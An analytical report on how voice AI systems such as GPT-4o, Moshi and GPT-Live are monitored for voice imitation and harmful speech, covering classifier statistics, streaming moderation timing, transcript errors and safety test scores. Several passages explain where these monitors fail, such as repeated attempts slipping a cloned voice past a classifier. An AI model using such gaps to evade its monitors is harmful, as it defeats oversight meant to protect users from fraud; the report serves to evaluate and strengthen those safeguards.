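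OpenAI doesn't explain why the language would matter to a check on the voice, but Gautam cites research showing that speaker embeddings also contain information about the language and the speaker's gender. If OpenAI's classifier uses a similar representation and mostly English references, the same system voice could get a lower score when it speaks Hindi. References in each language might then help. Without a breakdown by language, though, users can't tell whether calls in their language are more likely to end for no good reason.

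### Is the remaining risk "minimal"?

OpenAI concludes that the residual risk of unauthorized voice generation is "minimal" because the classifier catches every meaningful deviation. That conclusion depends on what the 100% catch rate covers and how well it would hold up in use.

The significance of a perfect score depends on how OpenAI defined "meaningful". The score would be impressive if people had listened to the clips and labelled every one that sounded wrong, but it would be guaranteed if OpenAI had counted only deviations beyond the classifier's own threshold. In the three-number example, a voice exactly halfway between the system voice and the user's has a similarity of about 0.82 to each, so it passes a threshold of 0.7 even though it resembles the user as much as the system voice. Real voices may not blend this neatly, but a high score against the reference doesn't rule out a strong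 resemblance to someone else.

Some of the test samples contain voices that the model had copied from a prompt, which is the kind of failure the test should include. The other samples may have been easier to classify, because ChatGPT's system voices are supposed to sound different from each other and recordings of real people may differ from synthetic speech in ways unrelated to the speaker, such as room noise. OpenAI doesn't mention gradual drift, whispering or deliberate attempts to get around the classifier. It warns that the synthetic speech it used as input for many of its GPT-4o tests may not capture intonation, background noise or people talking over each other. It doesn't say whether this applies to the voice test, but the warning is relevant because OpenAI linked some imitations to short, noisy inputs.

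The size of the test limits what a perfect score can prove. Suppose the classifier misses a share p of deviations and the test contains n independent deviations. The chance that it catches all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the classifier catches all 300 deviations in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. With 30 deviations, it could be almost 10%, and with 3,000, about 0.1%. These figures assume that the samples are independent. Three hundred clips of the same ten people would give weaker evidence than clips of 300 people, because if the classifier misses a voice once, it will probably miss it again.

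A miss rate of 1% would still support OpenAI's conclusion for accidental imitation. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a deviation and the classifier missed 1% of deviations, an unauthorized voice would get through in one conversation in a million. The conclusion is less convincing for attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If he could make the model imitate someone on every attempt, and each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, he would have about a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. Account review might well stop him first, since 300 terminated conversations would be suspicious.

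### What the precision hides

Unlike recall, precision depends on how common deviations are in the test, which OpenAI doesn't state. Let π be the share of test conversations that contain a deviation, R the recall and F the false alarm rate. Then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

If half of the test conversations contained a deviation, a precision of 0.96 with perfect recall would imply F = 0.04/0.96, or about 4.2%. Now suppose that one real conversation in 10,000 contains a deviation. Out of 10,000 conversations, the classifier would correctly stop one and wrongly stop about 417. The precision would fall from 96% to about 0.24%. A test set with fewer deviations would imply a much better classifier:

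| Deviations in the test set | Implied false alarm rate | False alarms in 10,000 real conversations | Precision in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2% | 417 | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0.46% | 46 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.042% | 4 | 19% |

These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of the deployed system, because the rate of one in 10,000 and the shares of deviations in the test set are invented. The top row is doubtful because a false alarm rate of 4.2% would end one in 24 conversations that contain no deviation, and users would quickly notice. Either the test set contained fewer deviations or its acceptable clips were harder than ordinary conversations. The published scores are compatible with all three rows, although the number of needless disconnections differs between them by a factor of about 100.

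OpenAI could reply that a false alarm ends a call, which the user can restart, while a missed imitation might help someone steal from a pensioner. This is a good argument for accepting low precision. Gautam uses similar reasoning to recommend a strict threshold for phone agents, because mistaking a bystander for the customer corrupts the conversation, whereas after rejecting the customer the agent only has to ask for clarification.

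Whether the strict check is justified depends on how many false alarms it causes for each deviation it catches. In the top row of the table, one missed deviation would have to do more harm than 417 needless cut-offs. A successful fraud could easily do that much harm, but an accidental imitation that only the user hears probably wouldn't. In the bottom row, the ratio is only about four to one, so the strict check is much easier to defend. The comparison also leaves out that people whose language triggers more false alarms get a worse product so that others are safer from fraud. OpenAI could make its case much stronger by publishing the false alarm rate for each major language.

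### Kyutai's test of Moshi

*Moshi* (2024) describes how Kyutai tested whether its full-duplex model, Moshi, keeps to its own voice. The test used 100 hours of generated conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker. Kyutai ran each segment of Moshi's speech through WavLM-large, a speech model it used for speaker verification, and compared the embedding with those of Moshi's first segment and the second speaker's first segment in the same conversation. Kyutai left out segments that started in the first 15 seconds so that Moshi's opening turn would not be compared with itself.

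Moshi's voice was closer to its own reference in 10,249 segments (98.7%) and closer to the other speaker's in 133 (1.3%). Kyutai also grouped the segments by start time to check for drift. The share closer to Moshi's own reference was 98.4% for segments starting at 20 to 25 seconds and 99.3% for those starting at 40 to 45 seconds. Kyutai concluded that using one consistent voice in Moshi's instruction tuning (a stage of training on example conversations) was enough to keep the voice stable.

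If all 133 segments were real imitations, Moshi would have copied the other speaker about once every 45 minutes of conversation. That would be a serious fault in a product with millions of users. The verification model may have misclassified some of the segments, particularly if they were short, but Kyutai doesn't report how many sounded wrong to a human listener. The drift result is encouraging, but it covers only the first 45 seconds, and Kyutai says Moshi can hold five-minute conversations.

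Kyutai's test is also easier to pass than a threshold. A segment counts as consistent if it is closer to Moshi's reference than to the other speaker's, however far it is from both. A third voice that scored 0.48 against Moshi and 0.36 against the other speaker would count as consistent, but the threshold of 0.7 in the earlier example would block it. Because the reference comes from the conversation itself, the test would also fail to detect an error if Moshi had started in the wrong voice and stayed in it.

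The Moshi figures can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's recall of 1.0. Kyutai measured how often a model deviates from its voice with no classifier to stop it, while OpenAI measured how often a classifier catches such deviations. The share of speech in which a wrong voice reaches the user is the deviation rate multiplied by the classifier's miss rate, but both rates have to come from the same model and use the same definition of a deviation. OpenAI has not published a deviation rate for GPT-4o.

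## Stopping speech while it is being generated

Users often hear part of a deviation before the classifier flags it, so multiplying the deviation rate by the miss rate underestimates how often users hear deviations. OpenAI warns in its developer guide *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* that a corrective instruction cannot retract audio the caller has already heard.

### Hold, check, release

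The safest design withholds every piece of speech until it passes. OpenAI describes how developers who build on GPT-Live can do this:

1. The application collects the model's audio in a buffer, a temporary store, instead of playing it, and uses pauses to split the speech into segments.
2. It waits for the transcript of a segment and checks it.
3. If the segment passes, the application plays the original audio. If the segment fails, the transcript is missing or the check takes too long, the application discards the audio and uses a fallback, such as a stock apology.
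4. If the user interrupts, the application empties the buffer and ignores any approval that arrives late.

Because of the third step, the assistant goes silent if the checker crashes instead of speaking unchecked. A voice classifier could use the same loop.

Buffering each segment until it passes the check delays the answer. Unless the model generates speech faster than it plays, the user waits 6.3 seconds for a six-second segment with a 0.3-second check. The application can check the second segment while the first one plays, so the user waits only at the start of each answer. OpenAI therefore advises most developers to monitor the transcripts while the conversation continues and to buffer only if they must check speech before playback.

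Speech discarded from the buffer stays in GPT-Live's context, so the model may refer back to an answer that the user never heard. OpenAI's older Realtime API, which developers use to access models such as GPT-Realtime-2, handles a similar problem when a user interrupts. On browser and phone connections, the server tracks how much audio has played and removes the unplayed part from the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*.

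### Running ahead of the listener

The wait shrinks or disappears if the model generates its output far enough ahead of playback. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building assistants, relies on this lead. According to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, a developer's output checks run after every 100 characters of transcript by default, and again when the transcript is complete. The model usually generates the transcript faster than the text can be spoken, so a check can often cut off unsafe output before the user hears it.

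How often the user hears harmful speech before the application can stop it depends on how far generation runs ahead of playback. At 150 words a minute, a batch of 100 characters is about 17 words, or 6.7 seconds of speech. Suppose the model generates speech three times as fast as it plays and each check takes 0.3 seconds. The first batch is ready after 2.2 seconds, and the check finishes at 2.5 seconds, when the user has heard about six words. The user would hear a threat in those six words, but the application could still stop one later in the batch. The check on the second batch finishes at 4.7 seconds, two seconds before that batch starts to play. Only the opening words can therefore play before they are checked, and the developer could prevent this by delaying playback by 2.5 seconds or reduce it by checking the first few words sooner.

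Without a lead over playback, every verdict would arrive 0.3 seconds after the user had heard the whole batch. Full-duplex models probably have a shorter lead than turn-based ones, because ten seconds of speech prepared in advance couldn't take account of something the user says two seconds in. OpenAI hasn't published how far ahead of playback GPT-Live generates speech.

### How much speech to judge at once

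The voice check can work on windows of any length. Longer windows give steadier scores, as the studies of short clips showed, and they require fewer checks per conversation, which leaves fewer chances for a false alarm. With one-second windows, a false alarm rate of 0.01% per window gives about a 3% chance of at least one false alarm in five minutes of model speech, if the errors are independent.

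The table shows what other window lengths would allow for the same 3%. It also shows how much the user would hear by the end of the first window if the system held back no audio and the model had no lead.

| Window | Verdicts in five minutes of speech | Words heard by the end of the first window | False alarm rate per window that gives 3% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 600 | 1 | 0.005% |
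| 1 second | 300 | 2 or 3 | 0.01% |
| 3 seconds | 100 | 7 or 8 | 0.03% |
| 5 seconds | 60 | 12 or 13 | 0.05% |

Despite its appeal, five seconds is long enough for an imitated voice to say twelve words, which is enough for "Mum, it's me, I've lost my phone, can you send money?"

Overlapping windows avoid some of this trade-off. A classifier could score the last three seconds of speech every half second, so scores would be frequent but still based on a reasonable amount of audio. But one second after a sudden change of speaker, two-thirds of the window would still contain the approved voice, and the score might not have fallen far enough to trigger an alarm. A developer could add a short window that triggers an alarm only when its score is very low, and use the long window to detect subtler deviations.

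### Waiting for a second alarm

Another way to reduce false alarms is to act only when the classifier flags two windows in a row. Suppose each window lasts one second and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, with independent errors. If one flag is enough to stop speech, the chance of wrongly interrupting a five-minute conversation is about 95%. Requiring two in a row reduces that chance to about 3%, the same as for a classifier that wrongly flags 0.01% of windows and acts on a single flag.

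But false alarms tend to cluster. If each one had a 50% chance of continuing into the next window, the rule would only halve the number of innocent conversations the system cut off.

Waiting for a second alarm also lets more of the wrong voice through. The second alarm comes a second after the first, and a single shouted word may be over by then. The classifier can also miss windows. If it flags 90% of wrong-voice windows, it has about an 81% chance of flagging both of the first two. It gets many more chances during a long imitation, but may not during a short one.

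Smoothing averages recent scores instead of counting alarms. In the invented example from the discussion of speaker verification, the system voice scored 0.96, the user's voice scored 0.36 and the threshold was 0.7. Suppose the system averages the last five one-second scores and the model switches to the user's voice:

| Seconds since the switch | Average of the last five scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
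| 0 | 0.96 | Passes |
| 1 | 0.84 | Passes |
| 2 | 0.72 | Passes |
| 3 | 0.60 | Blocked |

One bad score no longer ends the call, but the system takes three seconds instead of one to react to a real imitation. Unlike the two-alarm rule, an average reflects how bad a score is, so a single score of −0.4 would pull the average down to about 0.69 and trigger a block at once.

### Judging half a sentence

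Waiting for more words can reverse the word check's verdict as well as make it more reliable. "You can mix bleach with ammonia" is dangerous advice, but it becomes a warning if the next words are "if you want to end up in hospital". "To settle a crying baby, give it a spoonful of" is harmless until the next word is "whisky". A check that acts early will wrongly interrupt the first sentence, and it can't detect the problem in the second until the harmful advice is almost complete.

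*SentGuard* (2026), which covers typed text, treats this as a question of when to call the moderation model. Calling it after every token gives the shortest delay but requires the most calls and often means judging an incomplete thought. If the call waits until the whole response is finished, the model has the full context, but it is too late to intervene. SentGuard calls the model at the end of each sentence, which would resolve the bleach example. In speech, however, a 15-word sentence lasts six seconds, so the user may have heard all of it before the check starts.

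The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Alibaba's moderation models, including a streaming version that classifies each token as safe, unsafe or controversial. To train it, the developers took responses they had already labelled unsafe or controversial as a whole and looked for the token where the harmful part began. They cut each response off after a given token and had several language models continue it. A full-text moderation model then checked the continuations, and a separate language model judged the fragment without considering what might come next. The developers marked the start of the harmful part at the first token where the moderation model flagged at least 85% of the continuations and the other model also flagged the fragment. Every later token received the same label.

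The second test matters because language models can continue a harmless opening with something harmful. Even if most continuations of the crying-baby sentence recommended alcohol, the judge should not flag the words up to "of".

In use, the streaming version requires two flagged tokens in a row before it stops speech (debouncing). Each text token covers about a third of a second of speech, so the extra wait is much shorter than with one-second voice windows.

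The developers compared the streaming version with one that reads the finished response. They used the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For models with 4 billion parameters, checking responses token by token instead of in full reduced the average F1 (out of 100) from 83.7 to 81.8 on English responses, from 87.3 to 84.9 on Chinese responses and from 78.1 to 75.5 on a multilingual set. These averages are slightly high because, on each benchmark, the developers used whichever of two settings scored better, a strict one that counts controversial responses as unsafe or a loose one that counts them as safe. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports an average of 81.0 for the streaming version on six English benchmarks, using the strict setting throughout. The full-text version's strict scores on the same six benchmarks average 83.6, which is 2.6 points higher.

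That is a small loss of accuracy for the speed gained, but both versions make many mistakes. A moderator with 82% precision and 82% recall has an F1 of 82 and misses 18 of every 100 harmful responses. Waiting for the full text would catch about two of those 18. Some of the remaining apparent mistakes are disagreements about policy, since the benchmarks don't all define harmful responses the same way.

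Streaming tests of this kind, including the comparisons in *NExT-Guard* (2026), count a response as unsafe if the moderator triggers at any point. Their scores therefore reflect how the chance of a false alarm grows over a response, but not how it grows further over a call with many responses.

The Qwen3Guard Technical Report also measures whether the model flags unsafe content at the right moment. Human annotators marked the first sentence that became unsafe or controversial in each of 813 responses, and the model's first flag fell within that sentence in almost 86% of cases. This is encouraging, but the test excluded samples on which annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest. A flag in the right sentence may also come after the dangerous word. On 569 samples that included a reasoning model's written thoughts, Qwen3Guard caught unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in 66.8%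 of cases. It would take about 40 seconds to read 128 tokens aloud, though a voice assistant doesn't normally read out its reasoning.

*Predict, Don't React* presents StreamGuard, a moderator that uses the text so far to predict harm. This suits speech because the system can stop the audio before the harmful word is spoken. But it also stops the model for something it hasn't said, and in the bleach example the model might never have said anything wrong.

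A streaming moderator also needs less compute because it processes each token only once. A full-text moderator that checks the response every 32 tokens has to process the whole response so far each time. For a 320-token answer, that means processing 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens instead of 320, and the ratio grows with the length of the answer.

These results all come from written text. A speech system also has to match the words to the sound, and OpenAI notes that its Realtime models don't have enough information to align transcript and audio precisely. An application can't rely on cutting one offensive word out of a sentence, so it has to stop early and lose some harmless speech.

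Some rules require checking both the audio and the transcript. *AudioGuard* (2026) combines an audio detector with transcript moderation, and gives the example of misinformation in a public figure's voice. Neither the voice nor the misinformation is necessarily forbidden on its own, so the system can't apply the rule until the slower check has finished.

### What happens after an alarm

OpenAI's products respond to alarms in different ways, and developers can add their own responses.

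| System | Who runs the check | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI | Block the output, end the conversation |
| GPT-Live in ChatGPT | OpenAI | Steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message, show support resources on screen, end the call |
| Realtime API | OpenAI | Halt the conversation |
| Realtime API with the Agents SDK | Developer | Cut off the answer |
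| GPT-Live API | Developer | Block an action, send a corrective instruction, mute or discard the audio |

OpenAI chose to end a GPT-4o conversation when the model uses a cloned voice, which makes sense because the model might keep using that voice if the call continued. But ending the call would be cruel if the user had just mentioned suicide.

GPT-Live has milder options than ending the call, which OpenAI reserves for higher-risk cases. For conversations about self-harm, OpenAI has adapted ChatGPT's support flows, including crisis helplines, to voice. A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's may receive a notification when there are signs of potential self-harm. Separate monitors for biological and chemical risks can interrupt and end a call, or degrade the service for people who repeatedly abuse it.

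Milder responses also make false alarms less disruptive. Showing a helpline number on the screen unnecessarily is a small nuisance compared with ruining the call by disconnecting the user. The system could therefore use a low threshold for showing resources and a high one for hanging up. OpenAI hasn't published the thresholds it uses for GPT-Live, how often each response occurs or how much speech the user hears before the system responds.

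OpenAI's classifiers can halt Realtime API conversations that violate its harmful-content guidelines, according to the company's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). Developers can add stricter or more specific checks with the Agents SDK, and they can change the 100-character interval between checks or run a check only at the end. The quality of these checks depends on the developer. OpenAI's sample check cuts off any answer that contains the letters "Dom", so it would block the word "Domino's" as well as the name Dom.

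Developers who use GPT-Live can send the model a new instruction while it is speaking. OpenAI's example begins "Stop speaking immediately" and tells the model to refuse briefly and wait. The server acknowledges the instruction at about the time it enters the model's context, but this doesn't confirm that the model has stopped speaking. This method also relies on the model following the instruction when it has just misbehaved. To guarantee that the sound stops, the developer has to mute or discard it in the app's audio player or in a relay between the model and the caller, and clear any audio still waiting to play. Muting the caller's microphone has no effect on the model's speech.

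An application can control a voice model's actions more easily than its speech. If a caller persuades a shop's assistant to promise a refund, the caller will already have heard the promise, but the application can still hold the payment until a check approves it. OpenAI advises developers to keep such actions blocked if the check fails or times out.

### When both sides are talking

Full-duplex speech has no natural point at which to check what the model is saying. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* describes the transcripts as fragments with approximate times, in one stream for the user and one for the model. A sample fragment covers a fifth of a second and contains the words "What is". Fragments can arrive unevenly, and none marks the end of a turn. GPT-Live-1 offers developers optional turn detection, but a pause in the model's speech doesn't prove that its answer is complete.

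With the turn-based Realtime API, a developer can turn off automatic replies, moderate the user's finished message and only then request an answer, which adds some delay. With the default settings, a turn-based model may start generating its answer before the transcript of the user's message is ready. With GPT-Live, moderation is even more likely to finish after the answer has started, because the model doesn't have to wait for the user's message to end.

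GPT-Live supplies incoming and outgoing audio separately, so a classifier can examine the model's voice alone even when the user and the model speak at once. But the microphone signal may contain a television, another person in the room or the model's own voice from a loudspeaker, any of which could appear in a transcript as the user's speech.

The word check is affected more, because the meaning of what one side says can depend on what the other is saying at the same moment. Suppose a caller says, "I'm going to take the whole packet tonight," and GPT-Live says "yeah" halfway through to show that it is following. The output transcript contains only "yeah", which is harmless on its own. To find the problem, a check has to put both transcripts in order, using approximate times and fragments that may arrive late. The "yeah" lasts less than half a second, so the caller will almost certainly hear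 it before any verdict. The system can then only respond afterward, by interrupting with a safety message and showing a helpline number.

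## Checking what was said: moderation of transcripts

To compare the caller's sentence with the model's "yeah", a moderation system first needs both as text. A developer could instead train a classifier to judge meaning directly from sound, but OpenAI already had a text moderation model, written policies and sets of test prompts when it built GPT-4o's voice feature. Converting between text and audio let it reuse them, and OpenAI says this "greatly" expanded the evaluations it could run.

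Policies written for text are the easiest part of moderation to reuse for speech, because instructions for making a bomb are as dangerous spoken as written. A classifier that worked on sound would need labelled recordings of forbidden requests in dozens of languages and accents, and more of them whenever the policy changed. Transcripts are also easier to review by hand, since a person can search one instead of listening to a long call. But transcription errors make moderation based on transcripts less accurate, and it ignores everything in the audio that isn't a word.

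### What GPT-4o's system checked

OpenAI's transcript checks for GPT-4o were stricter on the user than on the model. Disallowed content from either could trigger a block, but the rule on erotic and violent speech applied only to what the user said.

| Whose speech | What the moderation model looks for | What the system blocks |
|---|---|---|
| User | Disallowed content in certain high-severity categories | The model's reply |
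| User | Erotic or violent language | The model's reply |
| Model | Disallowed content in certain high-severity categories | The rest of the reply |

If a harmless-sounding request leads to a gory story, the output check stops the story only if it falls into a high-severity category. If it falls outside those categories, which OpenAI doesn't list, the system relies on the model's training.

OpenAI also describes the rule on erotic and violent speech in two ways. In its summary of safeguards, OpenAI writes that the system blocks the reply if the prompt contains erotic or violent language. In the detailed description, the moderation model checks for a request for such content. The difference matters to someone who says, "My boyfriend hit me last night, what should I do?" She uses violent language but isn't requesting it, so under the broader rule she would get no answer when she is asking for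 help.

Transcripts also help detect copyrighted material. OpenAI adapted some of its text-based filters to audio conversations, and such a filter could catch a model reciting song lyrics. It couldn't catch a hummed tune, which the separate music filters are meant to detect.

OpenAI published precision and recall for GPT-4o's voice classifier but not for any of these transcript checks. It did publish a test of how often GPT-4o gives an unsafe answer to a spoken request, which shows how much moderation still has to catch after the model's training.

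### Turning typed tests into spoken ones

The test reused prompts that OpenAI had written for typed chat:

1. Voice Engine, OpenAI's text-to-speech system, reads a prompt aloud.
2. GPT-4o receives the recording and answers in speech.
3. A rule-based text classifier scores the transcript of the answer.

Because the prompts also exist as text, OpenAI could compare the model's answers to typed and spoken versions of the same requests.

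| Score | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Not unsafe | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Not over-refusing | 0.81 | 0.82 |

In an addendum to its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI defines "not unsafe" as producing no output that the relevant policy disallows. The other score measures how often the model does not refuse a request it should answer.

OpenAI concludes that the refusals it had taught GPT-4o in text carried over to speech. The scores support this, because the audio score would have been far below the text score if the training had not carried over. The model also refused slightly fewer acceptable requests in audio than in text, so it did not stay safe by refusing more often.

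The match is not perfect, though, because unsafe answers rose from 5% to 7%. OpenAI rounded the scores, so the true gap could be anywhere from one to three percentage points. OpenAI doesn't state the number of prompts, but with 1,000 independent answers in each column, the margin of error on the gap would be about two points, so a two-point gap would be barely distinguishable from none. The over-refusal rate is higher than the unsafe-answer rate in both columns. The model turned down nearly one in five acceptable requests, although the test presumably concentrated on requests that sound worse than they are.

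If a model answers 7% of difficult prompts unsafely, the live transcript check has to catch those answers, but the test doesn't measure how many it would catch.

### What clean test speech misses

OpenAI says that equations, code and text that depends on spacing or symbols don't convert well to speech, so it left such prompts out or edited them first. It also warns that a mistake in the results may come from Voice Engine, which produced the speech, rather than from GPT-4o. Such a mistake could make GPT-4o look safer than it is. For example, if Voice Engine garbled a request for a nerve agent and GPT-4o asked what the user meant, the test would count the reply as safe.

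The prompts that do convert well are unusually easy to understand. Each is a finished sentence in a clear voice, without the background noise and overlapping talk of a real call. People on the phone also restart sentences, trail off and break off to speak to others nearby.

To test whether accents affect GPT-4o, OpenAI used Voice Engine to generate user speech from samples of 27 English voices, recorded by men and women from a wide range of countries, and compared the results with those for three of its own system voices. GPT-4o's safety behaviour did not vary across the voices. Its scores on four tests of knowledge and common sense were marginally but not significantly lower for the diverse voices. This is good evidence that an accent alone doesn't weaken GPT-4o's refusals in English. However, GPT-4o processes the audio itself, so the result doesn't show how well the system transcribes those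 accents for moderation.

Like the live check, OpenAI's scoring covered only the words of each answer, except in tests such as voice cloning where it had to examine the audio. OpenAI acknowledges that a transcript would not capture background noises, sound effects or a wrong voice in the output. An answer with harmless words and a harmful delivery would therefore pass both the test and the live moderation.

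### The GPT-Live tests of July 2026

For GPT-Live, OpenAI built two new sets of prompts around the ways people use voice. The production set came from recordings of users who had agreed to share their conversations. OpenAI checked permissions and deletion requests, removed personal information, transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and scored it. For the synthetic set, OpenAI used its safety policies to generate difficult requests as text, focusing on the boundaries of each policy and rare cases, and then converted them to speech.

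The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the full-size model behind Advanced Voice Mode (AVM). Higher scores are safer. The mental health category covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The emotional reliance category covers output related to unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. OpenAI described the categories this way when it added them to its standard tests.

| Category | Production: AVM | Production: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: AVM | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
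|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The share of unsafe answers fell from 26% to 3% on production prompts about illicit behaviour, and from 28% to 2% on synthetic prompts about self-harm. GPT-Live-1 mini, the version for free users, made similar gains but is weaker on mental health, scoring 0.84 on production prompts and 0.81 on synthetic ones. Its predecessor failed more than half of the synthetic mental health prompts, scoring 0.47.

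Another model may have improved these scores. OpenAI ran the tests with delegation switched on, as in ChatGPT, so GPT-Live could pass a hard question to a larger model with its own safety training. That is the right way to test the product, but the scores may not apply when a developer connects GPT-Live to a different model.

OpenAI's choice of prompts also favours the new models, because it built the production set around cases in which the old models "were not yet giving ideal responses". If two equally safe models each failed on a random 10% of prompts, a test containing only the old model's failures would give the old model 0 and the new one 0.90. OpenAI's selection was clearly milder than that, because Advanced Voice Mode still scored 0.96 in two categories. The old models could score well on these prompts because an answer can be less than ideal without being unsafe, and because OpenAI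 compared GPT-Live with their latest versions, which it may have improved since the recordings. Still, some of the gain probably comes from the selection.

This makes the result for emotional reliance more troubling. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on the production prompts against 0.88 for its predecessor, on a test that should have favoured GPT-Live-1. OpenAI calls this a slight regression and says it isn't statistically significant. If OpenAI used the usual 5% cut-off and treated the two models' answers as independent, a six-point drop would be significant with more than about 270 prompts, so the test probably had fewer. With 200 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from 13 points worse to one point better. The scores are consistent with no change, but a real decline is more likely than an improvement.

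On synthetic prompts, the same category rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI says production prompts often include longer histories, more ambiguous situations and persistent attempts to steer the model. Dependence usually builds over many exchanges, so a prompt written to fit a policy may miss it. The production result therefore deserves more weight here, though the synthetic set is more useful for dangers that few real users have raised.

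For the production test, OpenAI says it transcribed the recordings and then generated the response, which could mean that GPT-Live received the transcript instead of the sound. If so, the test measured how the model responds to the words people say in voice conversations, but not to their voices. The synthetic test doesn't have this problem, because OpenAI states that it used the speech as audio input.

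### Why the scores are not rates in ordinary use

A score of 0.82 does not mean that GPT-Live-1 gives a harmful answer in 18% of conversations. OpenAI says that neither set of scores is a guide to performance across real traffic, because it selected difficult prompts and did not weight them by how often they occur. The rate in real use is

unsafe rate = Σₖ wₖ fₖ

where wₖ is the share of conversations of type k and fₖ is the share of those in which the model answers unsafely. The tests estimate f for some difficult types and leave out w. If one conversation in 1,000 resembled the emotional reliance prompts, a failure rate of 18% would produce 18 unsafe conversations in every 100,000. If one in 50 did, it would produce 360. The score is the same in both cases, but the harm differs by a factor of 20.

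Developers can estimate w by monitoring real use. OpenAI reported early online measurements for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm alongside its offline tests when it released the text model GPT-5.1. It described the offline tests as closer to a "worst case", typically very long conversations into which it had inserted undesired behaviour from earlier models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live includes no online measurements of this kind. Without them, the scores are useful for comparing models but much less useful for judging how many people a model harms.

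### The regressions in GPT-Live-1.1

GPT-Live-1.1 replaced GPT-Live-1 in ChatGPT in October 2026, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for it. According to kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, the new model and its lighter version, GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, generally match their predecessors in OpenAI's tests but do worse in four areas, which the outlet describes as sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and violence. OpenAI plans to investigate the causes and improve the results in later releases.

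Diario TI, citing an analysis by the website i-SCOOP, calls the four declines significant and attributes them to the ChatGPT version. It reports that the version for developers improved on GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories. That is odd because the same article says developers got the model that ChatGPT's paying subscribers already use. The difference could come from the instructions around the model, the model it delegates to, or the test itself.

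Neither outlet gives the scores, so the reported regressions could be minor, such as a fall from 0.97 to 0.94, or alarming, such as a fall from 0.82 to 0.60.

Emotional reliance stands out because GPT-Live-1 had already scored below Advanced Voice Mode on production prompts. If OpenAI used similar prompts for GPT-Live-1.1, this is the second decline in a row, and a small sample is a less likely explanation. OpenAI designed the update to make conversations more natural, and people may get more attached to a voice that sounds more human. That could explain the decline, but neither report makes the connection.

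### When the transcript is wrong

A moderation model can judge a sentence perfectly and still reach the wrong verdict if the user never said that sentence. The word error rate, which Wang and colleagues used to test how clearly VALL-E spoke, gives every mistake the same weight:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the speech recogniser replaced, D the number it dropped, I the number it added and N the number the person said. The word error rate is a poor guide for moderation, as some invented examples show.

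| What the person said | Transcript | Word error rate | Effect on moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I cook meth at home?" | "How do I cook meat at home?" | 14% | Misses a violation |
| "I'd never hit my kids." | "I'd hit my kids." | 20% | May raise a false alarm |
| "Um, so what's, what's the capital of Peru?" | "So what's the capital of Peru?" | 25% | None |
| Nothing, for four seconds | "I'm going to kill him." | Undefined, since N is 0 | Raises a false alarm |

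The transcript with the highest measurable error rate does no damage. For moderation, it matters more whether the error changes the verdict. Let e be the share of violations in which the transcript damages the important words, R the moderation model's recall on correct transcripts and R′ its recall on the damaged ones. The recall of the whole check is then

recall = (1 − e)R + eR′

Suppose the moderation model catches 82% of violations in correct transcripts and 20% in damaged ones. If transcription errors affect 5% of violations, the check as a whole catches 79%. For speakers whose accent raises the error rate to 20% of violations, it catches 70%. The system would then protect some groups of users less well than others, even though the moderation model treats identical text the same way.

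Accents can also cause false alarms, and a recogniser may invent text. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that about 1% of transcripts from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% (about four in every 1,000 transcripts) were harmful in themselves, for example because they described violence, made up facts about people or implied a false authority. Whisper invented text more often when recordings contained long stretches without speech, which put people with aphasia, a language disorder, at greater risk because they tend to pause more.

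GPT-4o's rule on violent language would block replies because of some of these invented phrases. A person who struggles to find a word could get no answer because the transcript contained a threat she never made. Voice sessions also contain a lot of silence. In a pricing example from Diario TI, a session open for an hour contains 12 minutes of conversation. Detecting speech first and transcribing only those parts should prevent many of the invented phrases, although pauses within a sentence are harder to remove.

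Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper as it was in 2023, so their 1% figure is not an estimate for ChatGPT in 2026. In its system cards for GPT-4o and GPT-Live, OpenAI doesn't name the recogniser that produces the moderation transcripts or give its word error rate for any language, accent or level of noise. The more recent evidence is about the voice model's own recognition. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says GPT-Live-1.1 recognises letters and numbers more reliably than before. i-SCOOP still advises developers to have their software validate names and digits and confirm them with the caller.

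The voice model can recognise a word correctly when the moderation transcript gets it wrong, and vice versa. If a user asks for a meth recipe, GPT-4o might recognise "meth" while the transcript contains "meat". The input check then passes the request, but the model can still refuse it, and if it answers, the output check can still flag the recipe. Transcripts of the model's speech should be more accurate than those of the user's because the audio has no traffic noise or microphone distortion, though recognisers make mistakes on synthetic speech too.

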